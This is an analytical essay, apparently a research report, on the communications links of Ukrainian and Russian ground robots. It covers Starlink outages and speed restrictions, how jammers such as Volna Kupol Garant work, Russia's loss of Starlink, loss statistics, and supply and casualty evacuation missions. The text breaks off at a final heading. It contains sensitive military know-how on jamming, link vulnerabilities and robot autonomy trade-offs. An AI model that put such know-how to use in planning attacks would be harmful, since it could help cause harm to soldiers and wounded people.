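This waiting added up during the two-and-a-half-hour casualty run that Eugene helped navigate for another unit. The unit's robot relied on Starlink alone, and he told CEPA that the connection dropped every five meters.

If he meant that literally, the link failed about 340 times, or once every 26 seconds. At 10 kilometers per hour, the robot would have covered the distance in ten minutes, so it must have spent about two hours and twenty minutes, more than 90 percent of the trip, standing still or barely moving.

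The interruptions together kept a wounded man within reach of Russian drones for two and a half hours, though no single one did much harm. Each time, the robot stopped, the link came back and the driver continued, as one would expect in a loosely coupled system. At the hourly risk assumed in the earlier illustration, the robot's chance of being lost is about 3 percent in ten minutes and 36 percent in two and a half hours. Eugene guessed that the odds were far worse and attributed the robot's survival to luck.

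Eugene's company tries not to depend on one kind of link. Its delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best. On the night CEPA describes, the robot used the mesh network and reached the front line in less than an hour. Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 Eugene said the company had lost two robots in its previous 60 missions, one to an operator's error and one to an FPV drone. He did not blame a lost link for either, although a robot that has stopped because it lost its link is easier for a drone to hit. Sixty missions are too few to show how much the extra links helped.

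### The crew and where it sits

Operating one robot takes several people. In the 92nd, Vitalik drives while Serhii sits beside him as co-pilot and navigator. Russian jamming often blocks GPS, so at night they navigate by the trees, towers and roads they see in video from a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter that flies near the robot. The Mavic's pilot is effectively part of the crew. A fourth soldier, Ruslan, brings the robot forward in a van and carries a shotgun against drones.

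The 3rd Assault Brigade involves even more people. Kyiv Post, which visited in November 2025, reports that an aerial drone scouts the route ahead of every evacuation robot, and that FPV drones often stand by to attack Russian troops or drones. Planning one soldier's evacuation typically involves at least half a dozen parts of the brigade. In the operations center, one staff member watches more than 25 video feeds and helps the commander decide when to send or redirect a robot.

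Extra cameras do not always help. While Kyiv Post's reporter was watching, a robot got stuck on a muddy path beside a wood, and nobody could tell from the screens what had caught it. The two operators spun its tracks until it came free, and never learned what the problem was. They could free it this way because the problem got no worse while they experimented.

People working on the same mission may also be far apart. Indyukhova reports that the pilot of "Dream", the supply robot that burned near Kupiansk, was 40 kilometers away from it, while the pilot of its escort drone worked at another command post about 20 kilometers away. The drone pilot can warn the robot's driver of a danger that the robot's camera misses, which adds slack but also adds a connection that can fail. If the two posts lose touch, the driver can still steer but no longer gets these warnings.

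An operator a few hundred meters from the robot can use a short radio link, with no relay or satellite in between. They may be able to see the ground directly, clear a cable from the tracks or reach the robot on foot and haul it out. But in Ukraine, anyone that close to a robot near the front is inside the kill zone. Russian crews without Starlink reportedly work this way, with handheld consoles, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* (2026) says this defeats much of the purpose of an uncrewed machine. Others near the operator can also be in danger. Rivero writes for the Modern War Institute that while he inched his Talon down the ravine in Afghanistan, the rest of his team and the soldiers guarding them sat exposed.

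An operator 40 kilometers away is much safer but knows only what the cameras show. If the robot gets stuck, the operator needs another robot or soldiers who happen to be nearby to free it. Ukrainian brigades keep engineering workshops of ten to twelve people near the front, which can often repair a robot within hours, but only after somebody brings it back.

When the operator moves back, the crew can no longer fix problems by hand and relies more on the link. Most Ukrainian units accept this because FPV drones kill so many people. Eugene's company sends nobody closer than 5 kilometers to the front if a robot can do the job. The forward relay robot is a compromise, since it puts an antenna near the working robot while the crew stays behind.

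### What a robot does when its link fails

Beskrestnov says that a robot that loses its control link either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. He does not explain the uncontrolled state, but the robot might keep following the last command it received. At 10 kilometers per hour, it would then drive another 28 meters in ten seconds with nobody steering. Designers can avoid this by programming the robot with one of three responses to a lost link.

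| Response | Supervision while the link is down | Effect on coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody is watching, but the robot takes no action that needs correcting | A driving error cannot grow, though the danger from drones does |
| Retrace the route | Software drives unsupervised until the link returns | Errors can grow, but over ground that the robot has already crossed |
| Carry on | Software drives unsupervised over new ground | One error can lead to another, such as a wrong turn into a minefield |

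Stopping is the simplest response to a lost link and usually leaves the most time to fix a driving error. It works well if the link is likely to return by itself. Starlink's satellites move across the sky, so a stationary terminal may regain its connection when another satellite comes into view. But if a house blocks the signal between the robot and a fixed antenna, a stopped robot stays disconnected until someone moves a relay or the robot moves on its own.

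According to TechUkraine, Lanka Robotics' software uses a camera to drive a robot up to 100 meters without a control link or satellite navigation. The robot can stay on course or return to the last point where it had a stable connection. The company had tested this on a training ground and was giving the system to military units for trials. Retracing a whole route was still a planned feature.

A robot limited to 100 meters of unsupervised travel would cover that distance in 36 seconds at 10 kilometers per hour. A cargo robot might end up in a ditch in that time, but it is unlikely to do much worse. If the limit were 5 kilometers, the robot could be unsupervised for half an hour, and its crew might not know where to start looking for it.

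On the 1.7-kilometer run, driving briefly without supervision might have been much safer than stopping each time the link dropped. If the link kept coming back, software that could drive 100 meters on its own could have kept the robot moving through interruptions five meters apart. The soldier might then have spent ten or twenty minutes on the road instead of 150, although the robot would have depended less on its link and had less supervision. But the software could also have misread the road and driven the stretcher into a crater.

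### Backup links and shared failures

A backup link lets a crew reach the robot when the main link fails, provided that the backup has not failed too. If two links are independent and each fails 10 percent of the time, both fail 1 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.10). A third such link reduces this to 0.1 percent.

The calculation changes if the links share a weakness. Suppose each link still fails 10 percent of the time, but both are down together 5 percent of the time because a satellite network they share, or satellite navigation, has failed. During the other 95 percent, each link must fail for separate reasons about 5.3 percent of the time to reach its 10 percent total. Both links are then down about 5.3 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053²).

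| How often a shared cause disables every link | Two links both down | Three links all down |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% of the time | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% of the time | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% of the time, so every failure is shared | 10% | 10% |

Even a small chance of a shared failure cancels most of the benefit of a third link. If the 16 connection points on the 92nd's robot were independent and each failed 10 percent of the time, all 16 would fail together about once in ten quadrillion attempts. No radio equipment is that reliable. Trees, jamming or a single explosion can affect many of the connections at once.

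The Latvian-made Natrix robot carries a Starlink terminal, a longer-range radio and a shorter-range one, so that if one link fails, another can take over. At the exercise in Latvia, dense forest interfered with Starlink, and soldiers flying a small radio-controlled drone reported that the tree line disrupted its signal too. Three links may therefore protect a robot poorly in a forest. A cable with a backup radio is probably better, because the cable still works where trees block the radio, and the radio can take over if a snag cuts the cable, though a blast beside the robot could destroy both.

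Stepanets lists three ways to lose Starlink: somebody destroys the terminal, electronic warfare or a cyberattack disrupts it, or the provider changes the terms of service. A second terminal helps mainly when one is destroyed. He adds that each frontline position typically has its own terminal with no connection to its neighbors' terminals, so a position can lose contact while a working dish stands a hundred meters away. Joining the terminals in a mesh would solve that problem, but it would not protect the units from a failure of Starlink itself unless some of them had another connection outside the mesh, such as a mobile network or a cable.

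Starlink failed for about two and a half hours on the night of July 24, 2025, affecting combat zones in Ukraine (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that relying on cloud services for command and reconnaissance was a "huge risk" and called for local systems that do not need the internet (Arab News, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Starlink failed again along the entire front on the morning of September 15 (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025, *Starlink fails again at the frontline*).

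Nobody seems to have published an account of how the July outage affected ground robots. Any robot that relied on Starlink alone would have lost contact with its driver, while one with a working radio, mesh or cable link could have continued. The losses can't be estimated without knowing how many robots were in use that night and which links they carried.

A similar outage would affect far more robots now. At October 2026's pace of about a thousand missions a day, about 200 robots would be on the move at any moment if each mission lasted 4.9 hours, the average for a Termit sortie. Those with only Starlink would all stop or drive on without supervision. Two and a half extra hours in the open would give each stranded robot a 36 percent chance of being lost, the same as on the casualty run. A crew can often send another robot to fetch one that has lost its link, but an outage along the whole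 front could also disable the recovery robot if it used Starlink.

One decision about Starlink's service can also affect the whole front, as a change in October 2026 showed. In early 2026, SpaceX had limited the speed at which terminals would work to hinder Russian drones, but Ukrainian military accounts were exempt. On October 14, those accounts began losing their connections at speeds of 72 to 161 kilometers per hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), which says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request and without warning. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports instead that the limit was 160 kilometers per hour on the first day and 60 to 80 on the next, then rose again.

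Either way, the limits were well above the speed of a ground robot. The Ark-1 reaches 40 kilometers per hour at most, and most robots travel much more slowly, so they probably kept their links. A faster aircraft scouting or relaying for them could still have lost its own. Low speed protected the robots only because the restriction was based on speed. A rule that lets only approved terminals connect would have stopped them too, as it did many Russian robots in February 2026.

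## Jamming, and what each side did when it lost its links

A robot can lose its link when a satellite provider changes its list of approved terminals, or when an enemy jams the signal by drowning it out with radio energy. In 2026 both armies faced jamming and new restrictions on their satellite service. People often argue that armies whose links keep failing will let their machines run without a link. Russia's experience partly tests this, because in February it suddenly lost a link that many of its ground robots used.

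### What a jammer does to a robot

A radio receiver picks up everything on its frequency and can decode the operator's commands only while their signal is strong enough relative to the others. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If an operator 10 kilometers from a robot and a jammer 2 kilometers from it transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 25 times as strong as the operator's (10/2, squared). An operator who moves back from 5 kilometers to 10 for safety cuts the strength of the signal reaching the robot to a quarter.

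A jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, and a remotely driven robot needs two receivers, one on the robot for commands and one beside the crew for video. If these use separate radios, a jammer near the robot may block the commands but not the video, so the operator can see the robot rolling toward a ditch but cannot stop it. Crews can respond by changing frequency, moving a relay closer or using a cable.

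Satellite navigation is easier to jam than most control links because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometers away and are extremely faint when they arrive. Jamming leaves the robot without a position. A related attack, called spoofing, sends imitation signals that give it a false position. A driver who can see the road can cope with both, as the 92nd Assault Brigade's crews do when they steer by trees and towers, but software that follows map coordinates might drive the robot off the road without raising an alarm.

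A jammer can drown out a satellite's signal at the terminal, or it can aim at the satellite and drown out the terminals' weak signals there. Starlink makes both difficult. It has more than 10,000 satellites, each overhead for only five to seven minutes, and terminals switch among them, according to Inside GNSS's *Can Russia's Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?*.

None of this damages the robot itself, and the link can return once somebody turns off or destroys the jammer.

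### Jamming one's own side

A jammer affects every receiver in range that uses its frequencies, including those of the army that owns it. Both armies mount jammers on ground robots to protect troops from FPV drones. If the jammer is 10 meters from the robot's own receiver and the operator is 5 kilometers away, then at equal power the jamming reaches the receiver 250,000 times as strongly as the commands. The crew therefore has to keep the jammer off the frequencies that control the robot or steer the robot by cable.

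Russian robots farther back may be at risk too. In May 2026 Beskrestnov, the adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, reported that Russian forces widely place jamming robots ahead of their troops with the antennas facing backward, according to The Insider. They do this to jam Ukrainian drones that have already flown past. But Russian soldiers and supply robots are also behind the jammers, and a robot coming up from the rear on a jammed frequency could lose contact with its driver.

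A jammer can also reach farther than its owners expect. Inside GNSS cites a 2025 Russian article about an anti-drone system made by Rossiysky Kupol, a company in Crimea. The system supposedly had a range of 20 kilometers, yet the article said it had "unintentionally suppressed" GPS in a neighboring European country, presumably Romania. The claim may have been partly a boast about the system's power.

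Nobody seems to have published a case of a ground robot stopped by its own side's jammer. Such cases may still be common, since armies seldom publicize these mistakes and an operator whose screen goes blank cannot easily tell whether a hill, an enemy jammer or a friendly one is responsible. A crew that guesses wrong might send a second robot into the same interference. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because the crew jamming to protect the trench and the crew supplying it can each follow a sensible procedure without seeing how the two conflict. But the system need not be tightly coupled. If the cargo robot just stops, a call to the jammer crew may be enough to get it moving.

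### Volna Kupol Garant

Russia's best-known attempt to jam Starlink is Volna Kupol Garant, or "Wave Dome Guarantor", also made by Rossiysky Kupol. Beskrestnov says it first appeared near Kharkiv in 2024. Around June 2026, Russia began deploying many more of these systems along the highway that links Russia to Crimea through occupied southern Ukraine, where Ukrainian drones had been destroying fuel trucks.

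The system fills six trailers and has eight dishes pointed at a passing satellite. Each dish transmits on one of the eight channels that Starlink terminals use to send data to satellites. Beskrestnov estimates that one system costs $1.5 million and "deafens" the satellite to terminals across about 20 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometers.

Ukrainian forces had identified ten of these systems by July and destroyed two, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones*, which cites Reuters. A crew commander in the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment said that his unit's Starlink drones flew normally again as soon as the unit hit one of the systems. His account is fairly good evidence of a local effect, but The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine's long-range drones* cautions that the details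 come from Ukrainian military sources and are hard for outsiders to check.

Russian claims go much further. The state news agency TASS later reported that the system was in mass production. Its defense industry source said that several devices could close off an entire region and that dozens could temporarily collapse Starlink. Analysts interviewed by The Insider were skeptical. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, doubts that the jammer can affect a satellite in orbit, because so little of its power would reach it. He also considers $1.5 million expensive for covering 20 square kilometers, which a drone can fly around. Anton Zemlianyi of the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center thinks the jammer creates noise over a limited area without harming the satellite. He and Samuel Bendett of the American research organization CNA accept that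 it has worked on some parts of the front. Bendett adds that such a strong transmitter is easy for an attacker to locate.

The systems' limited coverage supports the doubters. The ten systems seen by July would together cover 200 square kilometers, equal to a square about 14 kilometers on each side. To cover a kill zone 15 kilometers deep along just 100 kilometers of front, Russia would need at least 75 systems, costing more than $112 million.

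Bidochko points out that although Russia aims the jammer at aerial drones far behind the front, it also affects any ground robot that uses Starlink nearby. Probably few ground robots have come within range of one so far, since most of the reported systems protect roads and other sites in occupied territory. An aircraft that lost its link but kept flying at 100 kilometers per hour would cross the 5-kilometer circle in three minutes, while a ground robot that stopped would stay inside it for as long as the jammer kept working. The robot's crew may also have no other road to use.

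### Russia loses Starlink

By early 2026 Russian forces were using many illegally obtained Starlink terminals, some of them on long-range strike drones. After Ukraine's defense minister contacted SpaceX on January 29, the company imposed a speed limit of 75 kilometers per hour, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. At the start of February, SpaceX and the ministry introduced a "white list" of approved terminals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*. Terminals in Ukraine that were not on the list stopped working.

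This resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Russian robots lost Starlink while Ukrainian ones kept it, in the same war and the same weather. SpaceX and Ukraine imposed the cut-off to stop aircraft, so it was not a response to a change in how Russia used its ground robots.

According to The Insider, most Russian units that lost their links went back to radio control instead of sending out robots that drove themselves, which suggests that losing a link does not lead directly to autonomy. Radio control works poorly over uneven ground, and Ukraine can jam it. Units set up repeaters to form mesh networks, sent Mavic quadcopters to escort the robots, and used fiber-optic cable despite the risk of breaking it. Some operators had to stay with the robot.

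Each substitute had its own problems. An interviewee named Bohdan told CEPA that units often relied on a modem, a relay station 2 kilometers away and another beyond it, and that this setup was hard to operate. Mesh radios work well on aircraft, but www1.ru's *Mesh Network Vulnerability for "Geran" Drones Revealed After Starlink Shutdown* (2026) cites the Russian military observer Vlad Shlepchenko as saying that they are much less effective on the ground, where buildings and ruins block their signals. Raising the antennas helps, but The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone operators targeted soldiers who tried to install them on tall structures.

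On March 10 the commander of Ukraine's Signum battalion said that many Russian robots now had soldiers with them, which he took as a sign of manual control, according to Euromaidan Press. These robots were therefore under closer human control than before and depended less on a long link, but using them put people back in the kill zone.

Russian use of ground robots also seems to have fallen. Alexei Chadayev, who heads the Russian drone developer Ushkuynik, admitted this and said that robots without Starlink regularly lost their signal in any low ground. Ukrainian military intelligence also reported trouble with Russian ground and aerial systems, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Insider found some pro-Russian sources describing interruptions to supply by ground robot. The Russian complaints are more convincing than the Ukrainian reports alone, because Russian commentators had little reason to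 invent them.

### Other reasons why Russia did not automate

The cut-off shows that an army can respond to losing an important link with more human control or fewer missions. Lost links may still lead to autonomy in other cases, because several other things also held Russia back.

Chadayev blamed military bureaucracy and cost as well as communications. Commanders did not yet treat robots as expendable, and they feared losing an expensive, slow machine that FPV drones could easily hit. They found it easier to risk a soldier. By The Insider's figures, the payment for a dead Russian soldier, $206,000 to $234,000, equals the cost of 15 to 17 chassis of the Kuryer, a common tracked model. That is nearly $14,000 per chassis, whereas the same comparison for Ukraine gives less than $10,000 per robot, though the two figures do not cover quite the same things. Even so, the Russian commander's reluctance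 probably has more to do with how the army treats lost equipment than with a price difference of a few thousand dollars.

These causes also reinforce each other. A less reliable link makes losing a robot more likely, and a commander who has to answer for losses may leave the robots in storage. If the robots had been cheap and replaceable, the same commander might have kept using them despite a worse link.

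Russia may also have lacked software good enough to take over. Nobody seems to have compared the two armies' driving software directly, but self-driving was rare even in Ukraine. Bidochko cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. An army cannot switch to software that does not work yet, and a few months is a short time to develop it. The cut-off is therefore a better test of what units do immediately than of what engineers build over several years.

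Chadayev proposed mass production to lower the price, a communications network carried by balloons, better armor, more uses for each robot, and training for whole supply units. He wanted to restore the link and make losses easier to bear. The Insider's account of his proposals does not mention self-driving software.

Russia knew about the problem before the full-scale invasion. Its heavily armed Uran-9 lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials in Syria, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. Yet the Kuryer, which went into serial production later, is also remotely controlled, with a range of 3 to 10 kilometers. Russia has since sought its own satellite network, Rassvet. In November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using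 own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

### What the loss counts add

Ukraine's Defense Ministry publishes monthly counts of Russian ground robots hit by its aerial drones. Crews film each hit, and Brave1 checks it the way it checks Ukraine's own robot missions. The figures for 2026 come from Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026).

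| Month | Russian ground robots hit | Hits per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 460 | 14.8 |
| February | 293 | 10.5 |
| March | 215 | 6.9 |
| April | 223 | 7.4 |
| May | 323 | 10.4 |
| June | 370 | 12.3 |
| July | 456 | 14.7 |
| August | 511 | 16.5 |
| September | 498 | 16.6 |
| October | 466 | 15.0 |
| November 1–23 | 258 | 11.2 |

The daily rate fell by 53 percent between January and March, which fits the reports of falling use. Winter weather and the spring thaw could also have limited the use of robots or of the drones hunting them, but Ukraine's own missions provide a rough check. Its robots completed 7,511 missions in January and about 22,000 in the first quarter, so they averaged about 245 a day in February and March, almost the same as in January. The weather is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Russian decline.

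Hits on Russian robots rose again after April and by July were back at about the January rate, although Russia had not regained general access to Starlink. Perhaps its relays and cables had improved, or factories had delivered more robots. Ukraine may also have become better at finding them, in which case hits would rise without any increase in use. In June an analyst at the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, told The Insider that Russia would probably match Ukraine in numbers and find ways around its communications problems, but that its robots would remain less effective. The later figures fit that forecast, except that they give no sign of Russia catching up. Ukraine's monthly missions roughly quadrupled between January and October, while hits on Russian robots only returned to about their January rate.

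A recovery of this kind does not require autonomy, and none of these accounts attributes it to robots driving themselves. But a count of hits cannot rule out autonomy, because a burning robot looks much the same whether a person or a program was steering it.

The totals are doubtful too. The ministry's 4,073 hits up to November 23 exceed the General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022, reported by Vivdych, so the two institutions must be counting differently. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) describes the robots as destroyed or knocked out. Any that Russian mechanics repair could be counted more than once. The General Staff may also require stronger proof or have started counting ground robots late.

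Photo-based counts are lower still. Oryx and Válka.online had documented 71 Russian losses in the whole war by April 1, whereas the ministry recorded 968 hits in the first three months of 2026. Photo counts appear to miss many Ukrainian losses too, so they are weak evidence that the ministry's figure is wrong.

Production figures conflict too much to settle the matter. In April 2026 the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch put Russian output at hundreds of robots a year, according to Defence Blog, and estimated that robots handled about 0.2 percent of Russian military logistics. At that rate Russia would not have had 4,000 robots to lose. However, Russia's defense minister said that its forces had received several hundred in 2024 and planned for about ten times as many in 2025, with each group of forces organizing its own production. If they came close to that goal, thousands of hits are plausible.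 Workshops run by the troops would also be hard to find in the company registers that StateWatch searched.

The month-to-month changes are more useful than the totals if the ministry used the same method all year. They suggest a sharp fall after the cut-off and then a recovery, but they don't measure how many robots Russia has.

### Ukraine's restrictions in October and November

Ukraine also faced a restriction from October 14, when its military accounts with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing service at high speed. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71 percent below the previous month's average. One commander said his unit lost drones worth more than $1 million in the first night. Crews tested how fast their drones could fly before the link dropped and stayed below that speed, which made the drones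 easier for Russian troops to shoot down.

The restrictions ended on October 24 but returned in November. Zelensky said on November 12 that they applied along the whole front and over occupied territory. Two weeks later, a senior officer told Myronyshena (2026) that the restrictions applied only over occupied land (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source said that units had canceled some missions and lost extremely high numbers of drones on others. Responsibility was still disputed in December. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Elon Musk said he had restricted only Starlink.

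Farrell reported that October was nevertheless a record month for Ukrainian ground robots. The robots were probably too slow to lose their links. The aircraft crews at first slowed down or stayed home. Kuragina considers a mix of communications channels and more autonomous drones the most realistic long-term answer.

### Why jamming changed FPV drones

FPV drones are the best evidence that jamming can push designers toward autonomy. Their pilots often lose the video feed near the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone is too low for a clear signal. Ukrainian companies therefore built small computers that recognize and follow a target. The pilot chooses the target, the software locks on, and the drone can finish the attack after the link is lost. During those last seconds it operates unsupervised, although a person decided to attack.

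*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that by early 2025 autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Units could often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 12 percent success rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75 percent rate means about 1.3. They come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. The study also found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation for ground robots at that time, though several have since begun trials.

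Jamming gave designers a reason to remove the radio link, but even in FPV drones they could do that without removing the pilot. Software was one answer to jamming, and fiber-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control to the end, was another. The Kyiv Independent credits Russia with a "colossal advantage" in fiber-optic drones, some of which fly 50 kilometers or more from their pilots. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS. That was about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

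The pressure affects ground robots differently, partly because their software has a harder task. In combat, a drone's targeting software locks on from an average of about 1 kilometer. At 100 kilometers per hour, the drone covers that distance in 36 seconds, through mostly empty air, toward a target a person has already chosen. A ground robot can lose its link at any point in a sortie, and the Termit's sorties average 4.9 hours, about 490 times as long. The robot has to get past craters, wires and mud, and it usually has to return as well.

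The consequences of doing nothing matter even more. An FPV drone that loses its link during an attack will probably miss or crash, so software that succeeds only half the time is a great improvement. A ground robot can stop, and the link may return. At the hourly risk assumed earlier, the robot's chance of being lost while it waits depends on how long the link takes to return.

| Time until the link returns | Chance of losing the waiting robot |
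|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% |
| 1 hour | 16% |
| 2.5 hours | 36% |
| 6 hours | 66% |

If the crew's only aim is to save the robot, they should let the software drive when that is less likely to lose the machine than waiting for the link to return. For a ten-minute interruption, the software would have to crash, get stuck for good or wander off less than about 3% of the time. For a six-hour interruption, even software that failed half the time would be better than waiting. The drone threat along the rest of the route does not affect the comparison much, because the robot has to cover that ground either way.

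Short, random interruptions thus give designers little reason to automate more than a few meters of a ground robot's driving. They have a much stronger reason when a jammer stays on for hours or when there are more drones in the kill zone. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing communications among Ukrainian developers' current priorities. Returning may be enough for a robot jammed by Volna Kupol Garant, since it could back out over ground it has already crossed and let its driver choose another route.

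## Supply, evacuation and minelaying: what follows when a robot stops

Stopping after a lost link is safe only if the robot's load can wait. A delivery of water usually can, but a wounded soldier often needs to keep moving towards care. Mines that the robot has already laid stay dangerous whatever happens to the robot. Perrow's signs of tight coupling, such as little slack and few substitutes, therefore apply differently to supply, evacuation and minelaying.

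### A supply run

CEPA describes a night mission in which soldiers of the 92nd Assault Brigade packed their robots into a trailer and drove them toward the front. Until they unloaded, they could swap a faulty robot or call off the trip. On the robot's way out, a breakdown only delays the cargo. At the destination, soldiers have to leave their dugout to collect the load, so a delay there exposes them. On the way back the robot is empty, and the crew risks only the machine.

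After unloading, a supply robot can evacuate wounded soldiers. In 2025, FPV drones destroyed a pickup near Kupiansk and severely wounded one of the paratroopers in it. No other means of evacuation was left, so the crew of a supply robot that had just unloaded nearby sent it to fetch him, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025). In March 2026, a robot returning from a delivery in Kostiantynivka came across a group of soldiers and took their wounded comrade aboard, according to The Insider.

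If a load does not arrive, the crew can usually send another. Bidochko notes that robots let units split supplies into smaller loads and send them by several routes. Suppose each robot has a 70 percent chance of arriving. If one robot carries everything, the position gets nothing 30 percent of the time. If two robots carry half each and their risks are independent, the position gets nothing 9 percent of the time and half the load 42 percent of the time. The average amount delivered is the same in both cases.

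Heavy aerial drones can also replace a robot, and Bidochko says they already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. But each drone carries only about 10 kilograms and lasts roughly 100 missions, according to Eugene, the company commander in the 92nd. Replacing one 200-kilogram Termit load would therefore take about 20 flights, and a drone would wear out after replacing about five loads.

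### When the slack runs out

Supply becomes more tightly coupled as units give up other delivery methods. Bidochko writes that robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in Ukraine's 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and The Insider reports a similar share in parts of the Pokrovsk sector. If robots carrying 90 percent of supplies all stopped, the remaining methods would have to carry ten times their usual load. By January 2026, the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots were delivering 300 tons a month, up from 30 tons a month a year earlier. Replacing one day of those deliveries with drones carrying 10 kilograms each would take about 1,000 flights.

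Weather can interrupt robots and aerial drones together. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* (2025) reports that their combined share of supply fell to about 50 percent because of worsening weather and a shortage of drones. Other methods covered the rest, but it is unclear from this figure whether total supply also fell. Steady losses also use up spare machines. The Azov Brigade's robots bring in 20 to 25 tons a month, and Russian drones destroy more than ten of them each month. The brigade therefore receives at most 2.5 tons, or about 12 Termit loads, for each robot lost.

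The stock at the position matters even more than the number of robots. In April 2026, relatives of soldiers in the 14th Mechanized Brigade posted that the men were fainting from hunger. Gwara Media's *‘Soldiers faint from hunger’* quotes one soldier's wife as saying that drones brought food, water and medicine only every 10 to 15 days. The General Staff confirmed food supply problems at one position, and Kyiv Post cites reports of up to 17 days without adequate food or water. Syshchuk, a commander in the 121st Brigade, said that food came three days to a week late and that one gap lasted 12 days. The Kyiv Independent reports that he decided to withdraw his men when conditions allowed, without waiting for reinforcements.

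These accounts show how a late delivery can lead to a wider failure, though they do not attribute the delays to stalled ground robots. When hungry soldiers leave a position, they expose their neighbors' flank. Unrelated failures on separate trips are unlikely to cause gaps this long. If a crew sent one delivery a day and each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,100. Either a shared cause, such as Russian drones over every route, probably blocked most deliveries, or the unit attempted few of them.

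Seventeen days should be long enough for a higher command to step in, but bad reporting can keep it from learning about the problem in time. When the General Staff removed the commanders of the 14th Brigade and its corps, it accused them of concealing the true situation, according to The Kyiv Independent.

As a last resort, soldiers carry supplies by hand, as they do on the final stretch to some forested areas that Eugene's robots cannot reach. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that robot losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armor for supply runs again. Russian units also use horses. According to Bidochko, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated in a 2024 model that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. An army that returns to carrying supplies by hand loses much of that benefit.

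### An evacuation, stage by stage

Casualties usually wait a long time for a robot. In Eugene's sector the average wait was a week, and some waited a month. Soldiers have died waiting, even with intravenous fluids and pain relief. Douglas Davis, an American radiologist who volunteers in Ukraine, told Small Wars Journal that many soldiers lost limbs mainly because their evacuation was delayed after a tourniquet, a tight band that stops bleeding, was applied.

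Even so, the crew may be able to delay a rescue if the patient is not yet aboard. Eugene's team called off one rescue because conditions were too dangerous and brought the man out the next night, together with a second casualty. Remote medical advice can make such delays safer. In ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private “Spartak”* (2026), a soldier stepped on a mine, and doctors remotely advised his comrades on packing his wounds, which stabilized him until a robot could fetch him.

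If a robot stops with a patient aboard, he is left exposed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) describes how the First Separate Medical Battalion evacuated two men in one night, while a reporter watched from the control point. The battalion used its own MAUL, a wheeled robot with a combustion engine and an armored capsule for one patient. Planners spent the day plotting a 20-kilometer route around mines, barbed wire and FPV drones lying in wait beside roads, and the operators studied video of an earlier run. During the drive, navigators called out more than 70 numbered waypoints, and the operator steered around every stone and bottle in case it hid a mine.

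Commands took effect after about a quarter of a second. MAUL moves 1 meter in that time at its usual 15 kilometers per hour, and 2.8 meters at 40. The crew expected a trip to last three hours, but Russian troops need only 10 to 15 minutes to spot a robot and reach it with an FPV drone. At its usual speed, MAUL would cover less than 4 kilometers before the drone arrived. The crew therefore had to rely on jammers, armor and luck as well as driving.

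The first man got out safely. By then the operator was exhausted, so a colleague took over for the second trip. More Russian drones were in the air, but waiting was also dangerous because the other man had worn a tourniquet since 8:30 that morning and the battalion's commander feared that the road might be mined by the next day.

Soldiers at the position then loaded the patient the wrong way round, leaving the capsule's radio by his feet. As they closed the lid, an FPV drone exploded above the robot and lightly injured them. The crew could not immediately ask the patient whether he was hurt, so they had to choose a speed without knowing. The robot might overturn if they drove too fast, but another drone might catch it if they drove too slowly. The patient eventually reached the radio and told them that he was burning hot. The engine warms the capsule, which usually helps a patient who has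 lost blood.

The loading mistake would have been easy to correct on a quiet night, but during the attack it cut off information the driver needed, which is the kind of interaction Perrow describes. Both men survived, though surgeons had to amputate one of the first man's limbs.

### The 33-day MAUL rescue

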